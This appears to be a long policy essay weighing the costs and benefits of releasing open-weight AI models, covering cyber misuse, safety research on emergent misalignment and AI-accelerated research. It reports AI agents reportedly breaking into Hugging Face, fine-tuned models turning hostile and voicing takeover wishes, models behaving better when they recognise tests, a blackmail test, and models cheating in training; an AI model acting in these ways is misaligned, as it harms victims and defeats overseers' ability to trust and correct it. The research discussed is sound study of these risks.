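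### How Hugging Face used an open model for defence

The clearest example on the defensive side is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried using leading closed models through the developers' services. They had to send large amounts of real attack data, and the services' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

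Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. AI agents reconstructed what the attackers had done, identified which passwords and keys they had accessed, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on the company's own systems.

Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it when it published this account. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were responsible and that the two companies later worked together on an investigation.

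The time saved is probably a fair measure of what the open model contributed. Staff could have done the analysis without it, but more slowly, and days matter when an attacker may still hold working keys. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case is weak evidence of what the next release would add. Hugging Face's business also depends on sharing open models, although it says the episode is no argument against safeguards on closed ones. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

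Developers of closed models could provide part of this benefit by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. This wouldn't help an organisation that hadn't applied in time or couldn't share its data with an outside provider. But approved access would be more useful than published weights to an organisation without the hardware or skill to run GLM-5.2.

Organisations can already use better closed models for ordinary defensive work, so open models are most valuable to defenders for tasks that closed models refuse. Attackers also gain most from open models on those tasks.

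### Converting cyber losses into lives

Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which lets us compare cyber harm with his estimate for biological harm. At those values, $100 billion in damage is equivalent to losing 10,000 to 100,000 lives.

There seems to be no published estimate of what attacks using open-weight models cost. The nearest figure covers all kinds of AI. The FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The FBI said the true figure could be higher. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so most of the losses came from fraud and not the kind of hacking that AISI tests.

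| Damage | Amount | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | 89 to 893 |
| Largest single reported theft, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 146 to 1,460 |
| Hypothetical yearly damage | $10 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Hypothetical yearly damage | $100 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In a report on hacking groups, CrowdStrike describes a cryptocurrency theft that shows how much one successful operation can take. Its account does not attribute the theft to an open model.

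We also have to estimate how a release changes total damage, including by helping defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks would cause $100 billion of damage a year without the release. The release increases the number of equally damaging attacks, and defenders then use the model to prevent some share of the damage.

| Increase in attacks | Damage defenders prevent | Change in yearly damage | Equivalent in lives |
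|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $10 billion more | 1,000 to 10,000 lost |
| 10% | 5% | $4.5 billion more | 450 to 4,500 lost |
| 10% | 10% | $1 billion less | 100 to 1,000 saved |
| 50% | 10% | $35 billion more | 3,500 to 35,000 lost |
| 100% | 10% | $80 billion more | 8,000 to 80,000 lost |

A small increase in attacks can leave the world better off if defenders use the model well, but a large increase outweighs the same defensive gain. TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. That increase doesn't justify choosing the bottom row, because it covers one kind of attacker and several models, and the groups may have expanded for other reasons. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended, but these counts don't measure losses.

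Money is also a poor measure of some of the harm. A fraud victim's loss is partly the criminal's gain, so the damage to society may be smaller than the amount taken, although the victim's distress and the cost of security add to that damage. The harm from espionage has no obvious dollar value, and Vapor Panda's targets were mostly valuable for their information. If an attack closes a hospital and patients die, the estimate should count those deaths without converting them to dollars.

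At the low end of the conversion, cyber misuse would have to add $100 billion of damage a year to equal 100,000 deaths. That is about 112 times all the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. The reported losses are incomplete and predate the ARTEX attacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that present cyber harm from open models is well below Greenblatt's biological estimate. The cyber harm is also much less speculative, because the attacks are already happening. The main uncertainty is again a rare disaster, such as an attack that spreads through widely used software or shuts down a power grid. The probability of such a disaster can't be read from the 2026 tests or attacks, so anyone who includes that risk has to estimate it separately, as Greenblatt did for pandemics.

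## Estimating what safety research gains

Greenblatt is willing to accept deaths from misuse mainly because he expects open models to help safety researchers outside AI companies, but neither he nor other supporters have quantified that help. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter claim that openness aids safety, and Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the benefit of open weights enabling so much safety research is hard to overstate. But to credit a particular release with a benefit, one has to find studies that researchers could not have done as well with a closed model, a smaller open model or an older one.

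### What researchers need from a model

Some safety research needs only a model's answers. For example, a researcher can study how often a model lies by sending it questions through a hosted service.

Other work needs the deeper access that Greenblatt had in mind: unrestricted fine-tuning, helpful-only versions and activations. Researchers also steer models by changing the activations to see whether the answer changes. Repeating a published result requires exactly the same model.

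| What the researcher needs | With published weights | Through a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| To read and change activations | Yes, throughout the model | Not for ordinary customers; the developer could arrange it |
| To fine-tune on any data | Yes, and to save copies partway through | Sometimes, with the data and methods the developer allows |
| A version that doesn't refuse | Researchers can remove the refusals | Only if the developer provides one |
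| A fixed model for repeating results | Yes, as long as someone keeps a copy | Until the developer changes or retires it |

AISI lists the last point among the benefits of open models and says some of its own safety research requires access to the weights.

Researchers can do quite a lot of fine-tuning through a closed service. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained all the weights of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. For two open Qwen models, they used a cheaper method that trains a small addition and leaves the original weights unchanged. Casper and colleagues note that several studies showing how fine-tuning can strip safeguards also used closed developers' services. But the company sees the data and can reject it, which could rule out research on whether data filtering withstands a determined attacker.

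Even published weights are not enough for some safety research. Researchers can remove refusals from a finished model, but the result is not the same as a version that never learned to refuse. Without the training data, they also can't tell which documents a model learned from.

### How researchers studied emergent misalignment

One of the most discussed recent safety findings shows what each kind of access contributed. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code and sometimes said it wanted to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it worries them because a company could cause it by accident while adapting a model to a narrow task.

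The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose its eight main questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to those about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Betley's team trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the main discovery did not require anyone to publish weights. They also trained an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, whose internals other researchers could then examine.

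Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did this with two Qwen models of that size. They recorded the models' activations on test questions before the harmful training and used them to predict how badly each model would answer each question afterwards. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, which suggests that some of the pattern is present in the model before the harmful training. An ordinary customer of a closed service could not have done the experiment, because it requires reading activations.

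OpenAI's own researchers could read GPT-4o's activations. About four months after the original finding, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into patterns, to compare the model before and after harmful training. They narrowed 2.1 million patterns down to ten that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The most important was active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

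Wang and colleagues also had helpful-only versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, and they showed that reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score instead of examples to copy, could produce the same problem. In one case, training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. This was excellent safety research, and OpenAI did not have to publish any weights to do it. But nobody outside the company could check the findings on the same models.

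Outsiders could check whether the explanation held elsewhere. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open models and found that harmful training strengthened similar patterns, including ones related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering a single pattern made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team then searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for text related to these patterns, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This search relied on open data as well as open weights, so a typical open-weight release would not have been enough.

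Open weights therefore mattered less for discovering emergent misalignment than for explaining it independently of the model's developer. Independent explanations are valuable because developers have an interest in concluding that their products are easy to fix. But the example also shows that better access to closed models could replace much of what open weights provide.

### What large open models added

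Most of this work used models far smaller than those whose release causes the most concern. To test whether size matters, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open models, training one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They had each version complete 240 sentences that could reveal hostile or deceptive tendencies, and counted a model as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. They did this twice per model, with different random starting points.

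| Open model | Parameters | Runs with emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 1 of 2 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | none |

Only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both runs. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, but this figure comes from 13 models and depends on an outside guess about GPT-4o's size. A team with only small models might have concluded that insecure code is mostly harmless.

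Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open models every five steps during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. OpenAI's service doesn't provide such copies, so for GPT-4o they could only slow the training down. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment but did not show when it had begun.

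Costa and Vicente's study separates even more clearly into work that a closed service allows and work that needs weights. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer a questionnaire about morals while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, all four gave more extreme answers and contradicted themselves more often. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. They got all of these results by asking questions, so they could include closed models.

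To find out why, the researchers recorded activations in Qwen3-235B while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. The activations for different characters varied in fewer ways in the misaligned version, as if the model had lost some of its ability to tell characters apart. The researchers could not look for this in the GPT models. Their evidence is thin because they examined only one open model and trained each version only once.

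In a third example, AISI's Model Transparency team set out to check a method that Anthropic had used on its own models. Models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than they otherwise would, so Anthropic had used steering to suppress this recognition. AISI's team tried the same on GLM-5, a large open model from Z.ai, in a test that gives the model an opportunity to commit blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), a summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that steering with unrelated patterns, such as one about where to put books, changed the blackmail rate just as much as suppressing test recognition did.

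If that is right, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that the model had behaved well because it noticed the test. Developers who rely on the method to judge their own models would need to know this. With an open model, outsiders could test the method without asking the company that had used it.

### Whether safety researchers use the largest models

The LessWrong commenter who doubted the research benefit said that safety researchers were using an 8-billion-parameter model derived from R1 or a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of DeepSeek's full-size models. The commenter argued that these smaller models are safer to publish because they reach dangerous levels of biological skill somewhat later. The commenter added that developers would lose less business by removing virology from the smaller models' training data, because customers who want the best answers choose large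 models anyway.

Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. He thought there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter and some chance that they would be very important. He also said that people were using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and predicted that they would move to somewhat bigger ones. Models of that size, he noted, could come fairly close to the frontier. Another reply in the thread predicted that large models would become more useful as the tools for studying them improved.

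By 2026 the prediction about bigger models had partly come true, as the studies by Schreiber and Goldstein and by Costa and Vicente show. But plenty of safety research still uses models that fit on one or a few chips. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 open models from seven families, which would take a lot of computing power if many were very large. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), the researchers stopped at 14 billion parameters and said they lacked the computing power to test 70-billion-parameter models.

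| Study, 2026 | Largest open model |
|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 671 billion |
| Costa and Vicente | 397 billion (235 billion for activations) |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | 49 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 billion |
| *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* | 14 billion |

These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what share of safety research uses large models. The best available count covers all of science. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers for language models that researchers had actually used. The figures below are for the 29,000 papers from the first half of 2026 that used more than one family of models, which are more likely to be about AI itself.

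| Model family | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 62.1% |
| Llama | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 4.8% |

Researchers clearly use open models a lot, but Dunivin counted model families rather than sizes, and the Qwen family ranges from models that run on a laptop to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Kimi's best-known models have at least a trillion parameters, so its 4.8% is some evidence of interest in very large models. But researchers who query Kimi through a hosting company may not need the weights for their work.

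Older figures suggest that scientists tend to use small models. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used. They estimated that scientists had used models of more than 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times in total. Much of the use they studied was image analysis in fields far from AI, so the gap in safety research is probably different. They also found that researchers modified open models in 40% of the cases where they used them, compared with 18% for closed models, which fits the idea that scientists value being able to change a model.

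### Whether findings from small models carry over

Safety researchers sometimes need large open models because small ones don't always behave the same way. Emergent misalignment from insecure code is one example. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, other teams had tested the existing remedies on at most two models each, none above 32 billion parameters, and the problem appears less reliably in models of that size. A remedy that works on them may not work on a model that is more strongly affected.

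They describe another finding that did not scale. An earlier team had reported that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, were less vulnerable to damage from fine-tuning. This seemed to be true among small models. But the two models that became misaligned every time, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are both mixture-of-experts models.

Changing the training data can make small models useful again. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, including the small ones. Part of the reason is that their test questions were about harm and safety, which medical advice directly involves. The effect was nevertheless stronger in larger models. A researcher studying what happens inside a misaligned model could therefore start with a small one, but would need a large one to learn how serious the problem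 is in models that companies deploy.

Differences between model families can matter as much as size. Training on insecure code rather than secure code made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b score somewhat better on the hostility test, but made GPT-4o score clearly worse. Results from an open model may be a poor guide to a closed one even if the same company made both. This weakens the case for open weights as a way to learn about frontier models, all of which are closed.

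The commenter was probably right about 2025 but is less right today. A few important questions need open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but none of the studies above needed the newest such model. When Schreiber and Goldstein published, DeepSeek-V3.1 was about nine months old and Qwen3-235B was about a year old. Withholding a newer model in the meantime would not have changed their results.

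### What it costs to study a very large model

Publishing weights helps only the teams that can run them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, expected that two $10,000 Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each could run Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of three such Macs. Running a model on two desktop computers is also slow, which matters to a researcher who needs tens of thousands of answers.

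Renting is more practical for most laboratories. If each specialised chip costs $3 an hour, a round figure for illustration, the 64 chips in Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 would cost $192 an hour. A 40-hour experiment would cost about $7,700, and a month of continuous use about $138,000. A university group might afford such an experiment once or twice, but few could pay for the month. Fine-tuning would cost more, because training needs more memory than running the model.

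The computation required varies a lot with the type of study. Costa and Vicente recorded activations for 1,000 short prompts, which takes little time once the model is running. Training a sparse autoencoder, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, requires processing far more text.

Shared services and better software are bringing these costs down. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned their 397-billion-parameter model through Tinker, a service that trains open models on its own machines. Black, a researcher at AISI, and his colleagues built vLLM-Lens, a tool for reading and steering activations. On a single chip, they found it 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives, but said a planned version of a rival tool would match its speed. This supports the prediction that large open models will become more useful to researchers, though a speed test on one chip is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a model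 that needs 64.

### What structured access could replace

Greenblatt expects structured access to reduce the research benefit of open models, but how much it would do so depends on what the access includes. A company could let researchers use its machines to run experiments with a model's activations, helpful-only versions and copies from partway through training. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could also see its training data and internal tests.

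For some questions this would be better than an open release. Finding out whether a particular frontier model is deceptive requires studying that model, and a competitor's open model is only a rough substitute. Wang and colleagues could explain GPT-4o's behaviour in detail because they worked at OpenAI. Outsiders with the same access could presumably have done similar work.

AISI already has some of this. It reports voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and says its staff have priority access to top models. According to a job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, its Model Transparency team works directly with safety staff at frontier companies and helps review their arguments that a model is safe. Yet the same team does much of its published work on open models. Besides the GLM-5 experiment, its members reproduced a finding that models can become misaligned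 after learning to cheat in training, and published their trained models and data so that others could continue the work.

Even a government institute with good contacts evidently finds open weights useful, and most university groups have much less access. One reason open weights are useful is that a company can end an access arrangement, choose friendly researchers or restrict what they publish. If it does none of these things, other researchers still can't rerun an experiment unless they also get access. A company could reduce these problems by keeping old model versions available for years and letting an independent body choose the researchers.

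It could not offer access to everyone who might have a good idea. Open weights let a student with an unusual hypothesis test it without applying for access. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and most students will test their hypotheses on a small model.

### From research to lower risk

Research that requires open weights may still do little to prevent a catastrophe. Much of this research is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field to assess whether such understanding makes models safer. They say that behavioural tests are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. But they also say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that other methods handle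 badly.

That is a reason to give the research benefit less weight, but not to ignore it, because the methods may improve and researchers need models to improve them on. Barez and colleagues also list risks, including false confidence from partial understanding and deliberate misuse of the techniques. For example, research on how models represent refusal also helps people who want to remove it.

The most convincing evidence that a study lowers risk is that developers change what they do in response. After Betley's team reported emergent misalignment, OpenAI investigated the cause and proposed monitoring models' internal patterns as an early warning. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that companies check for misalignment at several points during fine-tuning, which a developer could easily adopt. Many other studies mostly lead to more studies, and their effect on the eventual risk is much harder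 to estimate.

### Estimating the value of one release

Someone judging a release can estimate its marginal research value by asking the following questions in order:

1. **Which safety questions would researchers use this model to answer?** The developer should name them. "It will help safety research" is too vague to check.
2. **Would an older or smaller open model do?** It usually will, unless the behaviour in question appears only in larger or more capable models.
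3. **Would access to a closed model do?** This includes ordinary fine-tuning services and any structured access that researchers can actually get.
4. **Who can run it?** A study counts only if a team has the money, equipment and skill to carry it out.
5. **How long will it stay useful?** As an example of what near-frontier models can do, an open model may be out of date within months. As a fixed object for experiments it can last for years. Trišović and colleagues found that even in the quickest fields, scientists typically used models that were more than three years old.
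6. **How much would the answers reduce the later risk?** This is the hardest question, and an honest answer will be a wide range.

Suppose 40 safety teams each want to use a new trillion-parameter model for a study in its first year. An older or smaller open model would serve 25 of them equally well, and closed access would serve another five. Four of the remaining ten can't afford to run the model, so the release makes six additional studies possible, not 40.

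The release is justified on research grounds alone only if those six studies prevent at least as many deaths as it causes. The table uses Greenblatt's figures, which imply 1.6 billion expected deaths from later AI.

| Deaths the release adds | Lives each study must save on average | Needed reduction in later risk per study |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 1 part in 9.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 1 part in 960,000 |
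| 100,000 | 16,667 | 1 part in 96,000 |

These reductions are tiny because one study is a tiny part of everything that will determine how AI turns out. Suppose the whole field produces 2,000 studies a year and together they lower the later risk by 1%. That would save 16 million lives, or 8,000 per study. Six average studies would then save 48,000 lives, enough to justify a release that adds 10,000 deaths but not one that adds 100,000. If the field lowered the risk by only 0.1%, six studies would save 4,800 lives, enough to justify only the release that adds 1,000 deaths.

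If takeover is much less likely than Greenblatt thinks, each study has to remove a far larger share of the later risk. If expected deaths were a hundredth of his estimate, each study in the last row of the table would have to remove about 1/960 of that entire risk, which is implausible for ordinary research. These figures also omit any help the release gives to capabilities research.

The result depends most on whether researchers could have used a substitute and how much their research reduces risk. A developer can check for substitutes after a release. Dunivin found gpt-oss in nearly 2,000 papers from the first half of 2026, within a year of the model's release. The developer could go through the safety papers among them and record whether the researchers trained the model or read its activations, or only sent it questions that a closed service would have answered.

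## When long-run effects count against release

Safety research is only one way a release can change the risk from later AI, and some of the other ways may increase it. Greenblatt's toll of 100,000 deaths a year is 0.00125% of the world's 8 billion people. He expects later AI to kill about 20% of people. If open models at the dangerous level lowered that share by 0.00125 percentage points, they would save 100,000 lives in expectation and make up for one year of misuse. An equal increase would double the loss.

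| Change in the share killed by later AI | Later deaths | Net result with one year of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Down 0.01 points | 800,000 fewer | 700,000 saved |
| Down 0.00125 points | 100,000 fewer | break-even |
| None | no change | 100,000 lost |
| Up 0.00125 points | 100,000 more | 200,000 lost |
| Up 0.01 points | 800,000 more | 900,000 lost |

The toll recurs every year, but the change in later risk counts only once. If these models were public for five years before far more powerful AI arrived, they would have to lower the share by 0.00625 points to offset the toll.

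Nobody can measure changes this small, so the verdict depends on how confident someone is about their direction. Suppose open models change the share by 0.01 points. Someone who is 60% sure that open models lower it expects 160,000 lives saved on balance, which is more than the deaths from a year of misuse. At 55% the figure is 80,000, which is fewer. The break-even confidence is about 56%. It falls to just under 51% for an effect of 0.1 points and rises to about 81% for one of 0.002 points. The larger the long-run effect, the less the misuse deaths matter and the more the verdict depends on the direction of the effect.

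### Public awareness

Greenblatt hopes open models will make people take later AI more seriously. One reason to expect this is that criminals and hobbyists soon try whatever an open model can do. Society then suffers small disasters while models are still fairly weak, and has time to react. A closed model may become much more dangerous before anyone outside the company notices.

The most striking warnings of 2026 have come from closed models, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* links Amodei's call for an industry slowdown to that year's hacking incidents, the best known of which is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Misuse of open models can alarm officials too, as the ARTEX attacks led the FBI to issue a warning. But Kimi K3's debut mostly drew attention to competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not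 support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of American models, and that dozens of companies responded by urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

People can also learn what AI can do without having the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that society can prepare if developers are open about their systems' capabilities and their own plans, even if they keep the technical details secret. Raising awareness is therefore probably a point in favour of release, but a small one.

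### Capability work by outsiders

Outsiders can do little to make a closed model safer or more capable. Publishing the weights helps them do both, and Bostrom gives reasons why either kind of work might gain more. Tests give clearer feedback on capability than on safety, so developers can fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside criticism may help it more. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because it benefits everyone and earns a company little. But safety researchers tend to publish their work anyway, so further openness may add more to capability research.

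Most users cannot improve on an open model, but some companies might be able to. Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is not very worried about capability work because he thinks people can use an open model but not improve on it, which is too strong for companies. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model skills and behaviour. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so another company with enough chips and expertise could have tried something similar.

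Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, still trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 7 months. Work like this mainly brings more companies closer to the frontier. It speeds up the arrival of far more powerful AI only if the leading companies learn from it.

### Designs that give away advances

Greenblatt would oppose a release that revealed important advances unknown to other leading developers. A model's weights show how it is built, and experts may be able to infer something about its training data from the probabilities it assigns to different words. He didn't consider this decisive in 2025, because most AI companies were leaking their ideas anyway.

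Anthropic, at least, now acts as if it has secrets worth protecting. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive.

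If McCandlish is right, who publishes matters a great deal. A company four months behind the frontier will usually have few ideas that the leaders lack, though one with fewer chips may have found a more efficient way to train. A leading company could give away much more. But keeping the weights private doesn't protect everything, because other developers can train on a closed model's answers if they can send it enough requests. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said that training on American models' answers can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

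### Revenue and investment at the leading companies

Open models might also slow AI down by cutting the biggest companies' revenue, as Greenblatt speculated. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open models and cut its coding costs by 90%. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

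It is much less clear that lost sales slow research. Bostrom describes the standard economic argument that companies invest less in new ideas when they can't profit from being the only seller. But if a rival gives away a model that is nearly as good, the surest way to keep charging a high price is to build a better one. Chip companies can also gain from free models, because people need chips to run them, and Nvidia signed the July letter.

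Anthropic's progress sped up over the past year despite competition from open models. That competition might still have slowed its progress, but not enough to prevent the acceleration. Lower profits could also lead a company to cut safety work before other work. The revenue effect is therefore a weak argument for release.

### A closer race

Bostrom was more worried about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the frontier. He gives the example of an AI system that is fully working but needs another six months of safety work. A developer nine months ahead could do that work and still be first, but one four months ahead would have to give up its lead. The same problem arises if a safe system is slower or less capable than an unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one won't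 wait.

He had published code and scientific ideas in mind, and an open-weight release usually reveals less. Open releases have also not steadily closed the gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open models had been catching up for a year and a half until January 2025, but that the trend since then varied by test. Epoch AI's later estimates don't show the gap narrowing either.

A close race would leave little time for a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. If the leading companies stopped and open developers carried on at their usual pace, a four-month lead would be gone in about four months. But that would also happen if those developers kept their weights private. Amodei says his main fear is an authoritarian government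 overtaking the United States in AI, and that whether that government's models are open is irrelevant to this fear.

Publishing a model's weights adds new competitors to the race, because they can build on it instead of training their own. Another Chinese open model would probably make the race only slightly worse, since several are already available. A release from one of the leading companies would do more damage, because it would give competitors the advantage that lets a careful developer pause.

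Faster progress could save lives, but it also leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, having it one day sooner would save up to about 220,000 people, more than would die from misuse in two years. Losing that day of preparation would cancel the gain if it raised the share of people killed by AI by about 0.003 percentage points.

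### Who ends up with the power

Supporters of open weights also hope to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Alexander compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it from a corporation to serfs. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but he doesn't expect power to spread evenly. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage, and that is likely to be a government or a rich company. When more independent groups have powerful AI, it is also harder for them to agree on limits and more likely that one of them will use it to cause great harm.

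Open models give customers an alternative, as Revolut's switch shows, and this limits what a closed developer can charge or forbid. But they don't give the public what the developer has internally. Anthropic employees using its most capable unreleased model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. These informal estimates are probably too high, since the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before. Even if the real benefit is much smaller, outsiders can't get it from open models that trail the public frontier by months.

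Bostrom also notes that a policy of openness can't guarantee that people will share in advanced AI if developers can abandon the policy later. Publishing a model today therefore does little to prevent a future monopoly unless companies keep publishing until AI is powerful enough to determine who holds power. By then, models would be able to do most of the things that Greenblatt thinks make open release harmful.

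### Models that speed up AI research

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt says that releasing open weights will probably be bad once models can speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of computing. Such models would help any well-equipped developer move faster towards systems that nobody can control, and safety work might not keep up.

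Anthropic's internal models have probably passed this point. METR found that scores on the company's general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. If AI accounts for at least half of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the overall pace to at least 1.45 times the earlier rate.

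The effect on algorithms alone is probably larger. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better methods, data and other improvements must have. If, for illustration, methods and compute had each contributed half of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, and AI would account for at least a factor of 1.9 of that 2.8. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted so much. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

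Anthropic has its own, higher threshold, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a 10 November filing that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall pace and by what it expects of future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

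The general lag gives a rough idea of when open models might reach the same level. The table uses lags of four months (Epoch AI's estimate), six months (how far GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.2, according to CAISI), and nine months (the middle of the range that *how far behind are open models* gives for private benchmarks).

| Closed models that may have passed Greenblatt's point | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
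|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| Anthropic's internal models of October 2026 | February 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |

The later dates are more believable. AISI found a lag of four months on an index of common benchmarks but up to eight months on METR's tests of the length of tasks a model can complete, and AI research involves long tasks. Also, these lags run from a closed model's release, whereas the dates in the table start from models that Anthropic may have been using only internally. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, but it has a large deficit on harder tests, so there is little reason to think it could speed up research as much as Anthropic's July models.

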